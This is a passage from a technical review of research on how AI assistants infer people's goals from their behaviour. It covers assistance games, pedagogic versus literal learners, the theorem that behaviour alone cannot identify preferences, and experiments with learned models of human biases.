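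This makes the calculation circular. The value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it. The right interpretation depends on how likely the person is to choose that action for each θ, which depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the person's choices and the robot's interpretations are consistent with each other. They do this at every step, working backwards from the end of the task.

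The test was a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. The person and the robot could both chop and slice, but only the robot could purée tomatoes or toast bread, so it had to find out which dish the person wanted. In one example, the robot first believes that the person wants salad, when they want soup. The person waits one turn. If the robot expects the person to be teaching it, it infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and it switches to soup. A robot that interprets the same actions literally gets the dish wrong.

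With four possible recipes and no initial favourite, the pairs succeeded this often:

| Person's rationality | Literal person and robot | Teaching person and robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

Teaching makes little difference when the person is very erratic, because the mistakes obscure the signals. The comparison also changes the person and the robot together, so it can't show which change caused the improvement. Every simulated person behaved as the robot's model assumed.

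Another problem arises if more than one code would work. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button for the blue object is the natural choice, but pressing it for the red object would be just as consistent if both players expected it. The equations don't determine which code a real person will use. People tend to settle on whichever seems most obvious, and a robot would need to predict that.

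Solving these games was also very slow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown how to turn such a game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, who chooses the robot's next action and a rule for what the person should do under each possible θ. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible θ. If the person can add one of two ingredients or wait, there are 3³ = 27 rules for three recipes and 3⁶ = 729 for six.

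Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of this search is unnecessary. The person knows θ, so once the algorithm has a plan for how the robot will respond to each action, it can calculate the person's best action directly, without considering other rules. Their method finds the same optimal solution and works when the person is noisily rational, or under any other model in which their choices depend on Q-values.

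With two recipes, the old method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07 seconds. With three, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new one solved six in 0.3 seconds.

Because they could solve larger games, Malik and colleagues were able to vary the person and the robot separately, using four recipes and three ingredients. In this cooking task, whether the person taught mattered more than whether the robot expected teaching. When the simulated person taught, the pair made the right dish 94% of the time if the person was perfectly rational and 91% if they were noisy, averaged over four human models in the robot. When the person acted as if alone, these figures fell to 70% and 41%. A literal robot that assumed perfect rationality succeeded every time with a perfectly rational teacher.

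The researchers also ran a pilot study in which 12 people each cooked with two robots, one that expected teaching and one that was literal. The robot that expected teaching did clearly better with five recipes, but there was little difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The participants knew which robot was the "student" and which was the "observer", which may have influenced their behaviour and ratings. Still, many said they had acted similarly with both, and one described choosing ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" with either robot.

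### When one round of teaching is enough

The faster method still has to plan over everything the robot might come to believe, which is too slow for most real tasks. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games where this planning isn't necessary because a single action can reveal the goal.

They first show how little a literal learner can get from one action. Suppose the action is one of k equally good choices under the true goal and one of m under the only alternative. If the learner's prior probabilities for the two goals are b and b′, then even with a perfectly rational person its belief in the true goal cannot rise above

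m · b / (m · b + k · b′)

In the lawn example, the pavement is the only good choice if the grass is off limits (k = 1) and one of two good choices if the grass is allowed (m = 2). With even prior odds, the ceiling is 2/3, which matches the literal learner's earlier result. If the prior probability that the grass is off limits were only 20%, the ceiling would be 1/3, and the learner would still assign a higher probability to the grass being allowed after seeing the walk.

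In Lazarski and Fisac's example, a person and a robot are building with blocks, and each has one left to place. One shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A literal robot that initially gives the second shape a probability of more than 2/3 always builds it, even if the person wants the first. It responds to a block at the side by adding one on top, and to a block on top by adding one at the side.

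A robot that expects teaching interprets a block at the side as a request for the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have started on top just as easily. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal leaves the person worse off. The lawn example has the same structure, since a person can walk on the grass to show that it is allowed and lose nothing. Lazarski and Fisac add that such a robot gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is inaccurate.

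However, the proof requires the person to be extremely rational. In the block task, the person chooses a signal by imagining how a slightly random literal robot would respond. Suppose that robot gives the first shape a probability of 1% and has a rationality coefficient of 1. By the paper's formulas, someone who wants the second shape then gains only about 0.02 points by starting on top instead of at the side, while a correctly placed block is worth 1 point. A perfectly rational person would always act on this difference, but a real person might not notice it and might start at the side. The robot would then confidently build the wrong shape.

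### Games with more goals

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study assistance games without such special structure. A person and an assistant play a game many times, and only the person sees a hidden state of the world. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both players that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The guarantee requires the person to follow one of the algorithms too, so it doesn't apply to people who choose in their own way.

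Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for the video game Minecraft. It helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

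The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant, and they compared eight human models. Two were trained to maximise reward for building the house, one with some randomness to approximate noisy rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions. The last three combined imitation with planning, using a method called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those a person would be likely to take.

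| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions when building alone (lower is better) | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The imitation rows show the versions trained on all the recordings. The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted human actions badly. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination of imitation and planning.

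This model has no explicit theory of teaching. If the recorded players did something to inform their helper, the model could imitate it, but it does not calculate what the assistant will conclude from each block. The assistant still learned to treat some actions as informative. When it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, the assistant removed the others in the same row.

In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained only to imitate human helpers.

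Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with a language model playing the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to conversations in which the assistant may need to ask what the user means. Here too, a language model plays the user, given either the true intention or one that the assistant is considering. The researchers made the assistant's internal model of the user different from the simulated user in the tests, because an assistant would not have an exact model of a real person.

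## From 2018: trying to learn the biases from behaviour

In most of the methods so far, researchers decided in advance how people depart from the best choice, and the machine only had to estimate a few numbers. But people have more biases than anyone has listed. An alternative is for the machine to learn the human model from behaviour, along with the reward.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained why more data would not be enough. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has nothing left to observe and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress even on this version of the problem.

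The table already predicts the person perfectly, so it can't be improved in the usual way, by making its predictions more accurate. A machine that follows it will behave exactly as the person does, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, the machine needs a way to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so for Christiano the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". For example, the table might show that someone cuts across the lawn whenever they are late, but it doesn't record whether they regret it.

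Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational. He doubted they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also warned against looking for human values in what the brain is optimising, because that is most likely something like reproductive success, which most people would not ask a machine to pursue for them.

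### Five explanations for one walk

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this worry as a theorem, which they presented at a conference in 2018. They call the human model a planner, p, which produces a policy p(R) from a reward function R. Together, p and R explain a person's behaviour if the person follows p(R). As in Christiano's version, the machine has complete information about the person's policy.

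The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose that the person at the corner of the lawn always takes the pavement to the bus stop. All of these pairs explain the walk:

| Planner | Reward function |
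|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | 10 points for reaching the bus stop, −2 for walking on the grass |
| Always picks the worst action | −10 points for reaching the bus stop, 2 for walking on the grass |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
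| Takes the pavement regardless of reward | 0 for everything |

A machine that adopted the first explanation would help the person catch the bus. If it adopted the second, it would try to make them miss the bus, and if it adopted the last, it would have no reason to help.

Adding roadworks helped to tell reward functions apart when we assumed the person chose perfectly, but new environments don't help when the planner is unknown too. Whatever the person does after the roadworks start, they get 1 point for it under the third explanation, and under the second they are still choosing the worst action for the opposite reward.

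Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine in this position does, there is a reward function it cannot rule out for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Regret is the difference between the best total reward available and the total the machine gets. If the machine has to choose one of two routes for someone and has no idea which they prefer, tossing a coin gives exactly half of the largest regret on average, and any other strategy risks more.

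### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

The paper's main contribution is to show that we can't choose among the explanations in the table by preferring simple ones. Scientists use that preference elsewhere because any set of data has infinitely many explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take any pair that explains the behaviour. A program that produces the pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that explains it. In the other direction, a program that produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce the pair "1 point for whatever this policy does, and a planner that picks the highest reward".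 Putting the two steps together gives

K(trivial pair) ≤ K(policy) + c₁ ≤ K(any pair that explains it) + c₁ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of the extra instructions. The last three explanations in the table are all trivial in this sense, so they are always among the simplest available.

The true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to include which of the person's actions are mistakes and how serious each one is, and the policy doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's wishes would have to quantify it for each. People also disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, and some change their minds after hearing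 an argument. These complications make a short formula unlikely, but the paper presents this only as a conjecture. A proof would need a definition of a reasonable explanation, and finding one would largely solve the problem.

A second result does not depend on the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward takes only a few symbols, so describing the person as wanting the bus and choosing well is about as simple as describing them as dreading the bus and choosing as badly as possible. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the person wants the bus or dreads it.

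The argument has a loophole, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language that can express basic operations, such as finding a maximum, in a few instructions. That seems fair, since designing a language around the right answer would require already knowing it. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this doesn't remove the trivial explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the trivial explanations in the table, but a machine could still meet that requirement by using one trivial explanation in half of all situations and another in the rest.

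### Assumptions that no observation can supply

People infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. Some are about which wishes are likely, such as the assumption that people generally want to avoid pain, and others are about what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

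Their poker example shows how much the inferred reward can depend on such assumptions. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better hand. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so the two compare hands and the winner takes the money. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the odds that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but in both cases Alice acts rationally given her estimate of Bob's cards.

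If Alice were a computer program, her code might settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below 50%. However, this works only if we know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that, and a brain has no labels. If Alice is human, most of us would wait for a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. This works well in practice, but only because we already assume that she plays sensibly when she knows the cards.

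The most extreme explanations are easy to dismiss. Assuming that people are not trying to fail rules out the explanation that the walker dreads the bus. But it doesn't help distinguish between the two people who join a gym and never exercise, since neither is trying to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some assumption is necessary, but their proof didn't settle how much a machine could learn with a modest one.

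### A neural network in place of a human model

Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, so a machine can apply what it learns about their planning in one environment to another. Shah said in an interview with Filan (2020) that he could not define "the same way" formally. In practice, they used one neural network as the planner for every environment, since neural networks tend to favour simple patterns.

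That assumption still allows the person who always chooses the worst action, so the researchers tried adding either of two others:

- The machine knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks.
- The person is close to optimal.

Their planner was a value iteration network. Value iteration is a standard method of finding Q-values. It starts with a rough guess and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. The network imitates ten rounds of this. In each round, one layer combines the values of neighbouring squares, like the sum over next states in the Bellman equation, and another takes the maximum over actions. Training can change how the first layer weights the neighbours, so the network can represent, for example, somebody who expects their moves to succeed more often than they do.

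The network takes in a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. To infer rewards from an observed policy, the algorithm keeps the network fixed and repeatedly adjusts the rewards in whatever direction brings the network's output closer to that policy.

When the rewards for some tasks are known, the machine trains the planner on those tasks, then freezes it and infers the rewards for the others. In the version that assumes a nearly optimal person, the machine first trains the planner to imitate simulated perfect choosers, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour. This is meant to keep the planner near its starting point, so that it picks up only the biases it needs. But how far it moves depends on details such as the length of training, so this is a rather imprecise way to express the assumption that the person is nearly optimal. Filan suggested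 penalising the distance from the perfect planner instead, and Shah agreed that this would probably be better.

### Twelve simulated people on a grid

The tasks were random 14×14 grids with walls and seven squares with positive or negative rewards. A move sometimes failed and sent the simulated person sideways. There were six kinds of person: one perfect, one naive about temptation, one sophisticated about it, one short-sighted, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version who chose by the exponential formula, making twelve in all.

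For each person, the machine received 8,000 demonstrations, each showing the person's policy for one grid. When it was given some of the rewards, it trained the planner on 7,000 of the demonstrations and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. To score the results, the researchers computed the best policy for the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum possible true reward it earned.

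They compared the two learning methods with machines that assumed perfect or noisy rationality. These machines used the same kind of network, trained on simulated people of the assumed type, to isolate the effect of the human model. The last column of the table gives the results for an exact planner, which calculates values directly and does not learn biases.

| Simulated person | Assumes perfection | Assumes noise | Learns from known rewards | Learns from a near-optimal start | Exact planner |
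|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Sophisticated | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% | 87.9% | 96.7% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% | 98.9% |
| Noisy only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
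| Noisy and naive | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Noisy and sophisticated | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 48.0% |
| Noisy and short-sighted | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
| Noisy and underconfident | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| Average | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

(For the perfect person and the near-optimal start, the paper's text gives 86.2%. Its own table of results assigns that figure to a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn, and gives 88.5% for the method as the paper defines it, so 88.5% is the figure used here.)

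On average, both learning methods did better than both fixed assumptions, but most of the improvement came from handling noise. For the six people without noise, assuming perfection and learning from known rewards both averaged 86.6%, although five of the six had a bias to learn. Shah and colleagues suspect that the task was forgiving, because most of the available reward comes from reaching the best square and staying there. If a biased person still ends up on that square, a machine that assumes perfection will find it too. The clearest evidence that the network learned a bias comes from the noisy people who struggled with temptation. The machine earned over 98% for them when it learned from known rewards, compared with about 76% when it assumed noise alone.

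Knowing some of the rewards helped less than Shah had expected. It raised the average score by only 3 points over the near-optimal start and lowered the score for six of the twelve people. Rewards are also hard to know outside a simulation. Filan mentioned a trick from economics: paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one, and the experimenter knows the reward. But this assumes that people weigh probabilities correctly, and overconfidence is one of the biases the machine is supposed to discover. Banerjee and colleagues also relied on known rewards, using 125 simulated trips over 25 roads to estimate each driver's three biases.

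### What happened without the extra assumptions

When the researchers left out both extra assumptions and trained the planner and rewards together from a random start, optimising the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum on average. Training them in turn instead earned −3.9%. The grids had good and bad squares, so optimising a random reward should earn about nothing. The problem described by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore affects a learning algorithm in practice as well as in principle.

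The same machine predicted behaviour very well. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards and tested how often each method predicted the person's next action. For the perfect person, the machine with the worthless rewards was right 72.4% of the time, and the one with the near-optimal start 63.6%. The exact planner, whose inferred rewards were almost perfect, was right only 25.7% of the time. Several actions are often equally good on these grids, which lowers all the scores. Choosing among these methods by their predictions would still have meant picking the one with the worthless rewards, as Christiano's argument would suggest.

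### Did the neural planner cost more than it gained?

Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning biases is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. They based this on the case of a perfectly rational person, where the exact planner scored 98.1% and the neural network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%.

Their full results support this conclusion for people without noise. The exact planner averaged 95.8% for those six, against 86.6% for the learned one, even though it ignored the biases that five of them had. The conclusion is wrong for noisy people, for whom the exact planner averaged only 48.1% and the learned one 92.5%. For the person who was noisy but otherwise unbiased, the exact planner scored 8.7%, almost the same as the 8.5% of the network that assumed perfection. The scores of these two methods are close for all the noisy people,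 so the exact planner probably failed because it assumed near-perfect choices, and precise arithmetic could not make up for that. Over all twelve people, the learned planner averaged 89.5% and the exact one 71.9%.

The experiment lacks the most useful comparison, an exact planner that assumes the right amount of noise. Shah told Filan that someone who assumed noisy rationality would do better without the neural network. That may well be true, and it would rescue the paper's conclusion, but the published results don't show it.

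All twelve people also had an accurate map of their surroundings. Filan objected that many human biases are mistaken beliefs about the world. Shah replied that a planner can contain a distorted version of the world, and that the network was free to learn one. But the network learned the same distortion for every grid, while real people misjudge different situations in different ways.

Shah and colleagues recommended that researchers build in what psychologists know about planning and learn the rest from data. Kim and colleagues later did this with their pedestrians and drivers by assuming limited foresight and learning how far ahead each person looked.

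A network that only copied the participants still predicted them better than Kim and colleagues' method did, by about 4 percentage points for pedestrians and 8 for drivers, but it does not separate people's wishes from their habits. In the pedestrian task, the reward learned by Kim and colleagues' method favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten kinds of situation compared, although participants more often waited in six of them. This is plausible for someone who wants to cross and is being careful, but nobody knows the participants' true rewards. On the highway, estimates of how people's foresight changed near another car varied a lot between training runs. The researchers suggest testing the inferred foresight directly, for example by putting people under time pressure.

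### People who are still learning the task

A fixed planner describes a beginner poorly. Someone new to the neighbourhood may cross the grass for a week before a neighbour tells them it is off limits. An observer who treats the walks before and after that alike will underestimate how much they mind breaking the rule.

In their May 2026 paper, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace the fixed planner with an assumption about how the person improves. At each step, the person chooses by the exponential formula, but uses their own current estimate of the rewards. Under this assumption, the total error in these estimates over time grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards the person receives.

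As with a person whose estimates have settled, the observer infers the rewards from how often the person has chosen each option:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) · [log(share of a) − average log share] + constant

The average is over all the options, and the observer fixes the constant in advance. Suppose the newcomer has β = 1 and believes for the first 10 walks that the grass is allowed, when it really costs 2 points. They take each route half the time during those walks and the pavement 88% of the time afterwards. After 100 walks, they have taken the pavement about 84 times, so the observer estimates the penalty at log(84/16), or about 1.7 points. After 1,000 walks, the estimate is about 1.96. It gets closer to 2 because the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record.

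Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the observer's error that holds with high probability. One part of the bound comes from chance in the person's choices and the other from the person's own early errors. If the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log T / T). In this case chance contributes slightly more than the person's inexperience, so watching a beginner is not much worse than watching an expert who makes random mistakes. A similar result holds for tasks with many states, although it gives less weight to states the person rarely visits.

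The limit gets worse when the person rarely picks some option, and it applies only once they have tried every option. The observer may wait a very long time for this with the careful walker with β = 5, who almost never crosses forbidden grass. The observer also has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the observer could predict the person's eventual habits with a total error that grows only with √T.

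They also point out that noisy rationality does not account for exploration. When a film viewer deliberately tries an unfamiliar genre to learn about it, the formula treats the choice as a sign that they expect to enjoy it. If the viewer stops sampling, the effect fades along with that of other early mistakes, but an error the person never corrects will keep misleading the observer. If the newcomer never hears about the rule, for example, they will go on taking each route half the time, and the observer will become more and more certain that the grass carries no penalty.

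## From 2019: testing whether it is safe to assume teaching

A learner that assumes it is being taught draws stronger conclusions from each action than a literal learner, so it makes larger errors when the person is only pursuing their own goal. In 2019 Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer for a designer who doesn't know whether people will teach. To answer this, they gave a short proof and reanalysed the coloured-tile walks that Ho and colleagues had collected.

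### A ranking of four pairs

The proof treats learning as a game in which the person and the learner share one score. Let H₀ be a literal person and H₁ a pedagogic one, R₀ a literal learner and R₁ a pedagogic one, and let U(H, R) be a pair's average score. R₀ is the learner that scores best with H₀. H₁ is the person who scores best with R₀, and R₁ is the learner that scores best with H₁. It follows that

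U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because no learner does better with H₁ than R₁ does.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ could have behaved like H₀ and would only behave differently to score at least as well with R₀.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because no learner does better with H₀ than R₀ does.

We can check this with the lawn example. Suppose the grass is allowed half the time, and score the learner by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth after one walk. A perfect score is 0, and a learner that stayed at even odds would score log(1/2), or −0.693.

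Take a literal person and a literal learner. Half the time the grass is off limits, the person takes the pavement, and the learner gives the truth a probability of 2/3. On a quarter of walks the grass is allowed but the person takes the pavement anyway, so the truth gets only 1/3. On the remaining quarter the person crosses the grass and the learner becomes certain of the truth. The average score is

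1/2 · log(2/3) + 1/4 · log(1/3) + 1/4 · log(1) = −0.477

A teacher with α = 1 takes the pavement on only a quarter of the walks where the grass is allowed. After a walk on the pavement, a pedagogic learner gives probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5 instead of 2/3 and 1/3. The four pairs score as follows:

| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | −0.340 | −0.313 |
| Literal person | −0.477 | −0.514 |

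In the order of the theorem, the scores are −0.313, −0.340, −0.477 and −0.514. Step 2 only needs a teacher who does at least as well with R₀ as a literal person would. The teacher doesn't have to be the best possible partner for a literal learner, and this one isn't, because a literal learner would learn most from someone who crossed the grass whenever it was allowed.

### What the ranking supports

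Milli and Dragan conclude that literal interpretation is more robust because both of the literal learner's scores lie between the pedagogic learner's best and worst. They are right about the worst case. On the lawn, the literal learner's lowest average with either kind of person is −0.477, while the pedagogic learner's is −0.514.

The ranking doesn't show that the literal learner is better on average. Its middle inequality compares two different people paired with the same learner, so it shows that teaching helps a literal learner, which is no reason to choose one. A designer can choose the learner but not the person, so the useful comparison is along each row of the table, where the learner with the correct assumption always performs best.

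On the lawn, the pedagogic learner is the better of the two on average only if more than about 57% of people teach, because expecting teaching gains 0.027 with a teacher and loses 0.037 with a literal person. If teachers are more determined and the learner knows it, both the gain and the loss grow, but the loss grows faster. The break-even share rises to 65% for α = 2 and 92% for α = 10. As α goes to infinity, the pedagogic learner treats a walk on the pavement as proof that the grass is off limits, so one literal person who takes the pavement when the grass is allowed gives it an infinitely bad score.

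These percentages depend on the task. In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, simulated people who were noisily rational got the right dish this often:

| | Robot expects a literal person | Robot expects a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 75% | 97% |
| Literal person | 48% | 41% |

Here, a robot that expected teaching did 22 percentage points better with a teacher and 7 or 8 points worse with a literal person, so expecting teaching is better on average if more than about a quarter of people teach. This share is approximate because success rates varied a lot between runs. When people were perfectly rational and the robot expected them to be, it hardly mattered whether the robot expected a teacher or a literal person.

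### When people try to teach

The theorem does not show how real people behave. Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of learner on walks by 60 participants from the coloured-tile experiment (Ho and colleagues report results for 58). Each learner had to identify the true reward function among eight.

The literal learner did at least as well as the pedagogic one with both groups. In the Show group, whose members knew that somebody would learn from their path, the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan call the result "perplexing" and take it to mean that a robot should be literal whether or not people are teaching. A more cautious reading is that assuming people were teaching did not detectably help with the group where it should have helped most.

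The pedagogic learner worked as intended. It did better than the literal learner, as the theorem requires, when the walks came from simulated teachers who followed the teaching formula exactly. The problem therefore had to come from a difference between the simulated teachers and real ones.

Milli and Dragan suspected that people who try to teach sometimes just do the task. They checked which model better described each participant. The literal model was better for 89.7% of the group who only had to cross the grid, but the teaching model was better for only 70.0% of the Show group. They then simulated people who mixed the two kinds of behaviour, in two different ways.

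In one version, each demonstration was either entirely pedagogic or entirely literal. When 70% of the demonstrations were pedagogic, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

The other version mixed the models at every step:

P(action) = q · P_pedagogic(action) + (1 − q) · P_literal(action)

The best single value for the whole Show group was q = 0.5. Even q = 0.01 or q = 0.99 fitted the walks far better than either pure model, presumably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some steps that people took. Simulated people with q = 0.5 reduced the pedagogic learner's accuracy only to 97%. But participants' individual values of q varied widely and tended to cluster at two levels. When Milli and Dragan simulated each person with their own value, accuracy again fell to 90%.

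This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the pedagogic learner would still have outperformed the literal one, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan infer that people also depart from the teaching model in other ways, which nobody has identified, and that these departures harm the literal learner less. They consider this a stronger argument for the literal learner than its tolerance of mixtures. The argument is plausible, but it generalises from a single task.

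Even when everybody is teaching, a pedagogic learner can do worse than a literal one if it misjudges the strength of teaching, α. The best α in Ho and colleagues' fits varied widely between reward functions, so a learner with one fixed value would often have the wrong one. On the lawn, a learner that assumes α = 2 when its teachers have α = 1 scores −0.347, slightly worse than the literal learner's −0.340. If it assumes α = 10, it scores −1.373, which is worse than if it had ignored the walk.

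### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic learner by giving it a more accurate human model, the step-by-step mixture. This model predicted the Show group's walks much better than the original teaching model did, but the learner's inferences did not improve.

They explain that a model can become better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring rewards. Their proof is an example with two possible rewards, three possible behaviours and nine observations. Here it is with walkers, some of whom keep to the far edge of the pavement:

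| | Crosses the grass | Takes the pavement | Keeps to the far edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass allowed (3 walks) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass off limits (6 walks) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A gives each behaviour the probability that matches these counts. For example, when the grass is off limits, it gives the pavement 1/3 and the far edge 2/3. Model B swaps those two numbers and is otherwise identical to A.

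We score each model's predictions by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the nine behaviours, taking the rule about the grass as known. Model A scores (2/3)⁶ · (1/3)³, or 0.0033, which is four times B's score of (2/3)⁴ · (1/3)⁵, or 0.0008.

To score each model's inferences, we start from even odds, apply Bayes' rule to each walk and multiply the probabilities given to the true rule. Only the three ordinary walks on the pavement leave any doubt about the rule. In model A, such a walk is equally likely under both rules, so the true rule gets 1/2 each time and the score is (1/2)³, or 0.125. In model B, it is twice as likely when the grass is off limits, so the true rule gets 1/3 once and 2/3 twice, and the score is (1/3) · (2/3)², or 0.148. Model B therefore makes better inferences, even though it is the worse predictor.

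(The paper prints the last expression with an exponent of 3 instead of 2. That would make B's score 0.099, lower than A's, so the claim holds only with the correct exponent.)

The learner in this example starts from even odds, but the grass was off limits on six of the nine walks, and Model B's mistake happens to make up for the difference. If the learner started with a probability of 2/3 that the grass was off limits, Model A would also score 0.148, and no other model could beat it because A matches the counts exactly. The example proves the claim as stated, but it partly shows one error cancelling another.

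The claim also holds when the prior is right. Suppose the grass really is allowed half the time, and people are literal perfect choosers who carry a bag on nine walks out of ten whatever the rule. One model gives the right probability for carrying a bag but puts the chance of taking the pavement at 75% under either rule. A second gives the right probabilities for the pavement but puts the chance of carrying a bag at 50%. The first model predicts better, with an average log probability of −0.89 per walk against −1.04. But it provides no information about whether the grass is allowed, so it scores −0.693 on inference, against −0.477 for the second.

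This happens because inference depends only on how the probability of a behaviour changes from one reward to another, while predictive accuracy also depends on what stays the same across rewards. Fitting a complicated model to people's walks can therefore improve its predictions in ways that don't help the learner infer the reward. In an extreme case, Shah and colleagues' neural network predicted a perfect chooser's actions best when the rewards it inferred were worthless.

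Milli and Dragan mention that one could instead choose the model that gives the best inferences on examples where the true reward is known. This is harder to compute because each adjustment to the model changes a sum over all possible reward functions.

### Teaching a machine with examples

The pedagogic learner has done better in later experiments. Several come from program synthesis, in which a person gives examples of what a program should do and a machine works out the program. The machine learns a program instead of a reward function, but it too can either take an example literally or infer why the person picked it.

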